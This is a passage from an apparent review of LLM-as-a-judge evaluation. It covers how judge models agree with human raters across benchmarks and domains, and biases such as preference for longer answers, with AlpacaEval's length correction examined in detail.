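The kappa of 0.48 probably understates how well judges would agree with people in a final check. It is low partly because judges picked a winner where people saw a tie, and a final check never has to choose between two responses. The 85% figure overstates agreement, because half of it could come from guessing.

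### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

The third benchmark, JudgeBench, has 350 items whose labels depend on which answer is objectively correct. Some judges did well on MT-Bench and badly on JudgeBench, and others did the reverse. The table shows kappa, with each judge's rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) |
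| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3rd) | 0.55 (13th) | 0.83 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.77 (17th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.83 (10th) |

Some of these changes in rank are unimportant. On MT-Bench, only 0.03 separates the scores of the judges in 5th and 15th place, so a small difference in score can change a judge's rank a lot. But Llama's fall of 15 places on JudgeBench reflects a real weakness, since its kappa there was 0.28 and the best judge's was 0.88.

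MT-Bench scores also reflect little of the progress between generations of models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. The benchmark records which answer people prefer, and several answers to an open question may be about equally good. A shop that wants to catch false promises would learn more from a benchmark of correctness, and more still from its own labelled replies. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to make the comparison fair, so some of these judges may do better in normal use.

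### How closely people agree with one another

If people disagree about a response, no judge can agree with all of them. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the resulting limit, which is the correlation a perfect predictor of quality would have with a given set of human ratings. If a second, similar group rated the same responses and the two groups' average scores had a correlation of *R*, the limit would be √*R*. For example, if *R* = 0.79, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.89.

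A second benchmark is how well a typical person performs. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates this by comparing each rater with the average of the others, and reports it alongside the limit for an ideal predictor. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) calculated both for the three SummEval experts. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. All the figures are correlations.

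| Criterion | Judge with experts' average | One expert with the other two | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The judge's correlations for consistency and relevance are almost equal, but the experts nearly always agree about consistency, so the judge is far worse at rating it than another expert would be. The experts disagree much more about relevance, so the judge is about as good as one of them at rating it. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because an average of three ratings is less noisy than an average of two.

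Agreement between human raters depends on how the ratings were collected. SummEval's experts rated the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see one another's earlier scores. Their agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The rise may partly reflect corrected mistakes and partly experts moving towards their colleagues' scores.

Human disagreement can also make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which five people decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A groundedness check makes much the same decision. Claude 3 Sonnet's alpha with the human majority was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.70 among the people, so by that measure the judge seemed as good as a person.

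The results looked different when the pairs were separated by how much people agreed. On the hardest 16% of pairs, people hardly agreed at all (an alpha of 0.04), while the judge's agreement with the majority was 0.37. On the 58% where all five people agreed, the judge's agreement with them was 0.83, and it gave a different answer in 11% of cases. People necessarily score 1 on these unanimous pairs, so comparing the judge with them is not entirely fair. But an 11% error rate where the right answer seems clear is still a problem, and the overall figure hides it.

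In extreme cases, even random labels can look acceptable. If two people disagree about a reply, a random label will agree with them at least as much as they agree with each other. The shop should therefore calculate agreement separately for replies on which all its staff agreed.

### One judge and two groups of people

SummEval also has ratings from five crowdworkers, who scored the same 1,600 summaries under the same instructions as the experts. Narayanan compared the Qwen judge's scores with both groups' ratings. Across the four criteria, the correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

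Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of between 0.61 and 0.63 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. A weak judge does not explain the poor predictions of their ratings either, because the experts' average predicted them no better than the judge. When Narayanan tried six Qwen models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

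Ratings can be reliable without being valid. They are reliable if similar raters would give the same scores again, and valid if the scores measure the intended quality. For coherence, the estimated reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Yet the correlation between the two averages was only 0.04, so at least one group was not measuring coherence as the study intended.

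Sixteen systems of varying quality wrote the summaries. Differences between the systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is no more than chance would produce. Differences between the source news articles explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, so the crowdworkers may have responded more to the article than to the summary.

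That makes the experts' ratings more useful for comparing systems, but it does not prove them correct. Narayanan could not identify the cause of the difference. The crowdworkers rated only once and did not see one another's scores, so the groups differed in procedure as well as expertise. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of judges. Still, an agreement figure means little without a description of the people who gave the ratings. For the shop, the right raters are the staff who handle returns, since they know what the policy allows.

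Judges can also be reliable without being valid. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured reliability by running the same judge three times. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.99 between runs, but its kappa with the correct answers on JudgeBench was only 0.29. One reason is that it consistently tended to favour a response because of its position.

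An average can also overstate a judge's reliability. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar looked for contradictions in which a judge prefers summary A to B and B to C, but C to A. The average rate was 0.8% to 4.1%, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one contradiction.

### Criteria with more than one reasonable rating

Sometimes a person finds two different ratings reasonable. For example, the criterion "addresses the customer's situation" is ambiguous, so a member of the shop's staff might accept either yes or no for the headphones draft. If the form allows only one answer, their choice may be close to arbitrary.

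Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show how forcing raters to choose one answer affects measured agreement. If half the staff answer yes and half answer no, they may hold firm and opposite views, or they may all think both answers are reasonable. The forced choices look the same in either case, and collecting more of them would not show which is true. A judge that accepts both answers might choose "no" where people who also accept both usually choose "yes". It would then appear to disagree with them even though it interprets the criterion the same way.

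Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking people and judges to mark every rating they consider reasonable. In experiments with eight judges and 11 rating tasks, this sometimes changed which judge ranked first. On a task of rating whether online comments were toxic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when only one rating was allowed. When all reasonable ratings were included, Mistral Small ranked first, and Sonnet's consistency with human decisions was 30% worse.

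Another option is to add "unclear" to the form and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The shop can then decide how to count those cases, for example as failures when checking for promises about money and as passes when checking tone. With forced choice, each rater makes that decision alone, and the form doesn't record it.

### Testing whether a judge can replace one person

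Since people disagree, it can be more useful to ask whether a judge agrees with people as well as another person would. Han and colleagues did this with 54 judges and three human experts. All of them compared answers with a reference answer, which a final check usually lacks. The average kappa between two experts was 0.80. Of the 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, but only 27 also had a kappa in or above the human range, defined as within one standard deviation of the human average. That standard is rather fragile because three experts form only three pairs.

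*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. The test removes one person at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining people about as well as that person did. It requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each item. It calculates alpha for the three people, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this many times. Alpha may fall by up to 10% of the gap between the human alpha and 1, and the judge passes if it stays within that margin in about 95% of the samples.

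On SummEval, the human alpha was 0.60, so the allowed loss was 0.04. Adding GPT-5.6 Terra's labels lowered alpha to 0.54, a larger loss than allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels raised it to 0.65.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models couldn't handle every format, which left 201 combinations of model and dataset. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 35% of them. Taking the best of up to five prompts for each combination raised this to 47%, but trying more prompts also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Results varied greatly between tasks. Every judge passed on one dataset of restaurant reviews, while none passed on a set of image captions, even though people agreed closely about the captions.

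The test needs fairly little data. In simulations with 100 items, it accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. Tasks with only two possible labels, such as pass and fail, need more items. On one real dataset with known correct answers, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and rejected all 36 that were less accurate.

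The test does not work when people barely agree, because the allowed loss grows with their disagreement. Random labels could pass when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum alpha of 0.2. A judge can also pass by following the majority while disagreeing with a smaller group, such as the few employees who know the returns policy well.

Even a judge that clearly passes the test may be unreliable as a final check. The test replaces only one of three labels, so the two remaining people can outvote the judge's mistakes, but in a live product the judge usually decides alone.

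## Which kinds of quality judges and people agree on

Agreement between judges and people may depend on how explicit the criterion is. Two employees of the headphones shop can check whether a reply mentions store credit by reading it, but they might disagree about whether it "addresses the customer's situation". If so, judge models should match people closely on factual criteria, less closely on relevance and tone, and least closely on criteria that require expert judgment.

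Studies of medical, educational, legal and counselling texts support it only in part. Trained people disagree almost completely about some yes-or-no criteria, and some judges agree with experts more about empathy than about relevance.

### Correct answers to medical questions

Agreement between judges and people is among the highest on factual criteria. In the HealthBench paper, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' on 34 yes-or-no criteria for medical conversations. The conversations covered seven themes, such as emergency referrals, and in five of them GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer judges may do better.

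In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges on five language models' answers to flashcards that German medical students use for revision. For 200 of the questions, ten physicians marked every answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. The judges did the same, and both groups could see the flashcard's own answer. Most of the judges were small or low-cost models, and all ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

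| Rater | Cohen's kappa with the physicians' majority | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One physician, compared with the other nine | 0.71 | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.62 | 84.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 81.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 69.2% |

Because the judges were scored against the majority view of nine or ten physicians, they should be compared with individual physicians who were also scored against a majority. By that measure, the best judge was about as good as a physician and the smallest was far worse. Two individual physicians had an average kappa of only 0.61 with each other, and using that figure instead would make Gemini 3 Flash look better than a physician. A majority is easier to agree with than a single colleague because it smooths out individual mistakes.

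The same physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.21 on difficulty and 0.60 on whether answers were correct. That fits the hypothesis, since the guidelines defined a correct answer but left difficulty to each physician's impression.

The physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, with a median rate of 2.7% on the easiest and 13.7% on the hardest, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained in 19,000 answers. The agreement figures exclude abstentions, so they do not show how the judges did on answers a physician declined to mark. A team that wants to send uncertain cases to a person cannot rely on judges like these to identify them, even if "unsure" is an option.

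### Yes-or-no criteria that people read differently

Essay scoring is a harder test of the hypothesis because one rubric can contain dozens of criteria of different kinds. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, used 631 short German texts by economics and medicine students. Two to five trained people had rated each text, mostly on yes-or-no criteria. The researchers replaced one person's ratings with a model's and checked whether alpha for the group fell. They tried 15 open-weight models with many different prompts. Llama 3.3 70B, one of several models that were already old, most often gave the best result.

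For 91 of the 103 criteria (eight of them total scores), at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a person without lowering alpha, but only 14.6% of all the combinations tested did so. The count of 91 also depends on choosing the best combination after seeing the results, and on choosing which person to replace. If one rater often disagrees with the rest, almost any sensible substitute will raise the group's agreement. Baumartz and colleagues also found that models could more easily match a group that agreed poorly, a weakness this method shares with *AltRA-Test*.

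The human ratings are a better test of the hypothesis. In one medical task, students had to explain circulation problems after a spider bite, and the same number of people rated every text. Each criterion in the table had a yes-or-no answer.

| What the criterion asks | Number of criteria | Alpha among the human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text mention a therapy or measure? | 6 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
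| Does it identify the most likely diagnosis? | 1 | 0.35 |
| Does it give organ-specific symptoms? | 2 | 0.09 and 0.32 |
| Does it explain which organs and systems are affected? | 2 | −0.02 and 0.46 |

People agreed well about whether a treatment was mentioned. They agreed much less about whether an explanation was good enough to count, and on one of those criteria all the raters gave the same answer for only 38% of the texts. Agreement on the diagnosis criterion was lower than expected, since a diagnosis should be as easy to look for as a treatment. Perhaps students hedged between several diagnoses and the raters differed on whether that was enough, but the ratings alone don't show whether this happened.

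The economics tasks fit the hypothesis less well. One criterion was a yes-or-no judgment of whether the text reached a clear conclusion, and another was a coherence score from 0 to 3.

| Economics task | Alpha for "reaches a clear conclusion" | Alpha for coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised nudges to save energy | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Pay gaps between pilots | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| A municipal wind park | 0.42 | 0.49 |
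| Relocating a startup | 0.54 | 0.37 |

In three of the four tasks, people agreed more about coherence than about the yes-or-no question on conclusions, although coherence sounds like the vaguer criterion. This is partly because alpha treats a near miss on a scale as a smaller disagreement, and a yes-or-no answer has no near misses. But that cannot explain why agreement on the conclusions question ranged from 0.04 to 0.54 across the tasks. In the task with the lowest figure, one rater seems to have defined "conclusion" differently.

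A yes-or-no format therefore doesn't make a criterion explicit. Raters also need to agree on what counts as a yes, which is easier when the criterion names something they can find in the text. Similarly, in the comparison of research reports described earlier, two judge models disagreed about twice as often on criteria about critical analysis as on criteria about listing things. The shop's staff should agree on whether a response "mentions store credit", but they could disagree on whether it "explains why a refund isn't possible".

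The students' total scores, with alpha between 0.57 and 0.75 in all eight tasks, were more reliable than their scores on most individual criteria because disagreements on separate criteria partly cancel out. For the same reason, a shop that validates only the weighted total of its rubric may find good agreement between the judge and its staff and miss that the judge is unreliable on the one criterion that should block a reply.

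### Fluency

The hypothesis leaves open the middle of the range, which includes relevance, completeness and fluency. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 11 models of the time could reproduce human ratings of these and many other properties, using JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of human ratings. The models were reliable on some tasks, but agreement varied a great deal with the property, the expertise of the human raters, and whether a person or a model had written the text.

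Language model judges have sometimes done poorly on fluency, though it might seem their natural strength. When Qwen2.5-32B judged the SummEval news summaries, it fell furthest short of a human expert on fluency.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge used very little of its scale when rating a related property. The study took 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers and had five models explain in one sentence what each speaker meant. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Three trained people rated each sentence in a sample of 60.

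The judge gave 59 of those 60 full marks for coherence. In its explanations, it typically called a sentence coherent if it contained no contradiction or obvious reasoning error. One of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped in the middle of a sentence, but the judge gave it an average of 4.88 out of 5 across all the excerpts. The human raters gave its sampled sentences 4.06, the lowest coherence score of the five models. A few lines of code that check whether a response ends with a full stop would probably have found most of the unfinished responses.

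### Advice, empathy and relevance

Replies to people with mental-health problems need both useful advice and a suitable tone, so they allow a direct comparison of the two. For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) collected ten replies to each of 1,000 messages, nine from language models and one from a human source. Three experts with psychiatric training and four judge models rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven properties. The judge models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025.

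The paper rates the judges as mostly reliable on guidance and informativeness, less certain on empathy, and mostly poor on relevance. These ratings don't measure how well the judges assess individual replies, which is what a final check must do. For each property, the researchers averaged each of nine writers' scores over all 1,000 conversations, then compared the judges' averages with the experts'. Errors on individual replies largely disappear in an average of that size.

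Other figures in the paper make it possible to estimate agreement on single replies. If *b* is the judge's average offset, *s*ₕ and *s*ⱼ are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, and *r* is their correlation, the mean squared difference between the two sets of scores is

MSE = *b*² + *s*ₕ² + *s*ⱼ² − 2*r* *s*ₕ *s*ⱼ.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings of guidance, the paper gives an MSE of 0.923, an offset of 0.248, and standard deviations of 1.082 for people and 0.982 for the judge. Solving for *r* gives 0.60. The table shows the results of this calculation for six properties, as a range across the four judges. The "consistency" column is the paper's own figure for the averages, an intraclass correlation that ignores any constant offset.

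| Property | Consistency on averages | Estimated correlation on single replies | Judge's average offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.53 to 0.61 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.62 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Helpfulness (whether the reply eases distress) | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.51 to 0.59 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.47 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
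| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.33 to 0.46 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.33 to 0.44 | +0.05 to +0.43 |

A judge whose average scores look excellent can still be mediocre at scoring individual replies. A correlation of 0.6 means that the judge's scores account for just over a third of the variation in the experts' scores. That may be enough to choose between two models for a product, but a pass mark based on those scores would wrongly pass or fail many individual replies.

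The contrast between advice and tone is also smaller than the hypothesis predicts. On single replies, the judges' ratings tracked the experts' almost as closely for empathy as for guidance. The larger problem was that the judges scored too high. GPT-4o's empathy ratings averaged 4.78, compared with 3.96 for the experts. A company could correct for a constant offset by setting a higher pass mark for tone, as long as the judge still ranked the replies in roughly the right order.

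The judges and experts agreed least on relevance, although staying on the subject seems more explicit than showing empathy. One likely reason is that nearly all the replies were relevant. The experts' average was about 4.5 out of 5, so there was little real variation to correlate. These judges might still catch a reply on entirely the wrong subject, as even crude similarity scores can, but the data contain too few such replies to test this. Badawi and colleagues also give no figure for agreement between the experts themselves, so it isn't clear how much better a judge could have done on any of these properties.

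### Whether something is present and whether it is complete

Legal reasoning can be judged both on whether it includes a step and on how well it carries out that step, so the two can be compared. In cases about freedom of expression, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state interfered with it and, if so, whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 such cases and had it write assessments, using three prompts with different amounts of guidance.

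Three senior law students then marked whether each step was present and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5, using the court's own assessment for comparison. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did the same at high reasoning effort. These models were among the leading ones of 2026, unlike most of the judges in the studies above.

| | Agreement among the students | Judges compared with the students |
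|---|---|---|
| Step is present | 97% exact agreement (kappa 0.14) | 96% to 98% agreement |
| Step is comprehensive | 87% within one point (alpha 0.09) | Rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 |

Agreement is near-perfect on the explicit question and very low on the vague one. This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it first seems, because neither result is entirely clear.

The students found about 98% of the steps present, so a judge that always answered "present" would have agreed with them about as often as the best of the three judges did. The lawfulness step under the prompt with no guidance gives the best evidence on whether a judge can notice a missing step, because GPT-5.4 left it out most often. The students found it in about 90% of the assessments and the judges in about 82%, so the judges were stricter on this step.

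The ratings of comprehensiveness have the opposite problem. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because they agreed with one another (an alpha of 0.41) far more than with the students. But the students hardly agreed with one another either, and that limits how well any judge could do. If the students' alpha of 0.09 is a fair estimate of the correlation between two of them, the reliability of their average is

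*R* = (3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23,

and even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about √0.23 = 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is then a moderate result, although Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still a weak one. This is a rough estimate from a small study. The students gave most steps a 4 or a 5, which leaves little room to tell good work from very good work.

Averages were again more dependable than single ratings. The students and all three judges agreed on how the three prompts ranked for comprehensiveness and for conciseness. For conciseness, however, DeepSeek's scores were on average 0.44 points above the students' and Claude's were 0.54 below.

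A case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey shows why comprehensiveness is hard to rate. The court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large quantities of these papers for hidden messages, and its reasoning about necessity relied heavily on this point. GPT-5.4's assessments addressed necessity but left the point out. Raters who check only that the necessity step is present will pass these assessments, even though raters who know what the step should contain would fail them.

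A shop can avoid much of this difficulty by listing in advance what a reply should contain. It can then ask a judge whether the reply mentions store credit, the deadline and how to send the headphones back, rather than how complete the reply is. The essay ratings suggest that people, at least, agree much more on questions of that kind.

### Meaning that a speaker only implies

The interview study shows that a judge can penalize a correct response when the task requires going beyond the literal text. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored one-sentence interpretations for faithfulness to the interview, while human raters scored them for accuracy, nuance and coherence. In one excerpt, an interviewer says, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot." A model described the interviewer as astonished. The human raters gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 because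 it introduced information the speaker had not explicitly stated.

The judge also made the opposite error. In another excerpt, the speaker says little more than "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this sentence full marks for faithfulness, while the human average was 2.22. The judge seems to have rewarded sentences that shared the excerpt's topic and penalised those that drew an inference, even a safe one.

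Han and colleagues chose these excerpts because the disagreement was large, so the excerpts are not typical. The rank correlation between human and judge scores was 0.60, but with only five models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The human raters were also only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55 for one person's ratings and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three people's ratings.

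The same weakness could affect the headphones question. If a customer writes, "I've only worn them once", a good reply assumes the box has been opened, although the customer never said so. A judge that accepts only explicit statements might flag that reply as unsupported.

### Professional work and research proposals

Products of expert work are at the far end of the range, where a rater has to weigh accuracy, judgment and presentation together. *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark, has tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast, that take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which, and usually need more than an hour for each comparison.

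Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also built an automatic grader from GPT-5 to make these comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The five-point gap understates the difference, because the measure gives half credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%. Measured from that baseline, the grader's agreement with the experts was at most about three-quarters of their agreement with one another.

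The grader also did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which the paper links to models' tendency to favour their own writing. Both the grader and the experts agreed most about weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so the comparisons get harder as models improve. All these figures come from pairwise comparison, and the researchers still recommend human experts for grading.

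Judging research ideas has proved harder still. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts considered better. The best model matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs (about 55), compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Since this was the best of several models, luck may explain some of its lead over chance.

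Newer models did no better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored close to chance (50%), and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below it. With so few pairs, a score somewhat below 50% could be random variation.

Under the hypothesis, both tasks should rank near the bottom, since neither "better work" nor "better proposal" is an explicit criterion, but this does not explain the difference between them. People agreed with each other at least as much about the proposals as about the professional work, although the two studies measured agreement differently. Yet the best model trailed people by 17 points on the proposals, while the grader trailed them by only 5 on the professional work. Experts can evidently share an unwritten standard, and how much of it a judge has learned seems to vary by field.

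## Preference for length, formatting, order and a model's own writing

A judge can agree fairly well with people overall and still make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Researchers have looked mainly for four preferences: for longer responses, for formatted text, for the response in a particular position, and for the judge's own writing. Position matters only when a judge compares two responses, so it cannot affect a final check of a single response. The other three preferences can, although much of the evidence about them also comes from comparisons of two responses.

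### Padding an answer and cutting one short

Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies. Longer answers are often better. For example, a judge should prefer a reply that offers store credit and explains how to post the headphones back over one that only offers store credit. But if a reply is longer only because it apologises three times, the judge should not score it higher.

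Most real pairs of answers differ in both content and padding, so a judge that prefers the longer answer may be responding to either. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used two tests to separate these. In the padding test, a model expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 by adding elaboration but no new facts. A judge should call these pairs a tie or slightly prefer the short version. In the truncation test, a program cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, ending each at the end of a sentence. Here a judge should prefer the complete version.

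The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Padding score | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

A judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect truncation result, so that test is of little use without the padding score. All five judges favoured complete answers over truncated ones, but the first three also favoured answers padded with filler.

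Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be due to chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored those pairs by actual length. The tests ran in spring 2025, so none of the judges is recent.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. It raised GPT-4o's padding score from −0.04 to +0.26 and lowered nobody's.

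False details can also mislead a judge. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges that compare two answers about a picture. In one example, the question asked for the name of a park. The correct answer was that the name is not visible, while the other answer gave an invented name and said it was on a bench. The judge picked the answer with the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked directly.

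On one benchmark, GPT-4o was 59 points less accurate as a judge when the more detailed answer was the worse one. Equalising the lengths of the answers only reduced the gap to about 45 points. A length limit would therefore not stop a judge from rewarding a reply for false detail, such as the promise of a free courier the shop doesn't offer. Zou and colleagues had more success with a judge that first corrected the answers against the picture and then compared the originals with the corrected text, which raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

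### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

The best-known correction for length comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's. It uses 805 requests, and in 2024 both the judge and the baseline were versions of GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the result. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when prompted to be concise.

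Their correction predicts each verdict from three things: which models wrote the answers, how much the answers differ in length, and how hard the request is. The probability that model *m* beats baseline *b* on request *x* is

*P*(*m* wins) = logistic[(θ*ₘ* − θ*_b*) + φ · tanh(Δ / σ) + (ψ*ₘ* − ψ*_b*) γ*ₓ*],

where logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*). The θ terms stand for the general strength of the two models. Δ is the difference in length, σ is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so another hundred words count for less when an answer is already much longer. The last term allows for requests that suit one model better than the other.

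After fitting this formula to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all requests. Suppose the model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with a strength difference of −0.5, but its answers are one standard deviation longer. If φ is 1 and the last term is zero, its predicted win rate is logistic(−0.5 + 0.76) = 56%. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to logistic(−0.5) = 38%.

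With this correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on whether its prompt asked for short or long answers. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite statistically significant.

A cheat could exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for the few strong ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small reduced this to 12.2%.

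The length correction also has problems in less extreme cases. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs some long and some short answers from every model to separate the model's quality from the length of its answers. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length its instructions asked for.

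Zeroing the length term also removes the effect of everything that goes with length, including useful content. Arena, which adjusts its rankings for style in a similar way, acknowledges that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* argues that length raises win rates mainly because longer answers hold more information, and it therefore compares answers of similar length. It is also unclear whether a judge should ignore length completely. AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because people in their data showed a similar preference for longer answers.

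A more basic limitation for a final check is that the method corrects a model's average score over hundreds of requests, so it cannot show whether a single padded reply deserved its score.

### Three measurements that disagree

Three studies from 2026 reach quite different conclusions about how much length matters to newer judges.

| Study | What the judges compared | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
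| Norman and colleagues | Chatbot answers from MT-Bench | Correlation between the difference in length and the verdict | Below 0.011 for all 21 judges |
| Soumik | Short answers and padded versions | Net preference for the longer answer | −0.12 to +0.44 |
| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries of the same news article | Share of decided pairs that the longer summary won | 74%, or 57% after length control |

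Norman and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen over the past two generations of models. That cannot explain why their results differ from Soumik's, because all five of Soumik's judges are among the 21 they tested. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has a correlation of 0.001 in one study and the highest padding score in the other.

The statistics measure different things. A correlation between length and a judge's verdicts on ordinary answers doesn't separate the effect of padding from the effect of content. It would be close to zero if the judge ignored length, but also if the judge rewarded padding and the longer answers happened to be worse in other respects. Comparing it with the correlation for human verdicts on the same pairs would help, but Norman and colleagues don't report one.

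Their correlations are also surprisingly small, between 0.0004 and 0.0103. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02. The calculation may have cancelled out a real effect of length, perhaps through the way it combined the two orders in which the judges saw each pair. Norman and colleagues warn that they used one prompt and one measure, and they do not claim that length bias has disappeared.

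The 74% that Zarei and colleagues report probably overstates the bias. Many of the first drafts missed the target length, mostly by being too short, so a judge that preferred a full summary to one of those drafts was probably right.

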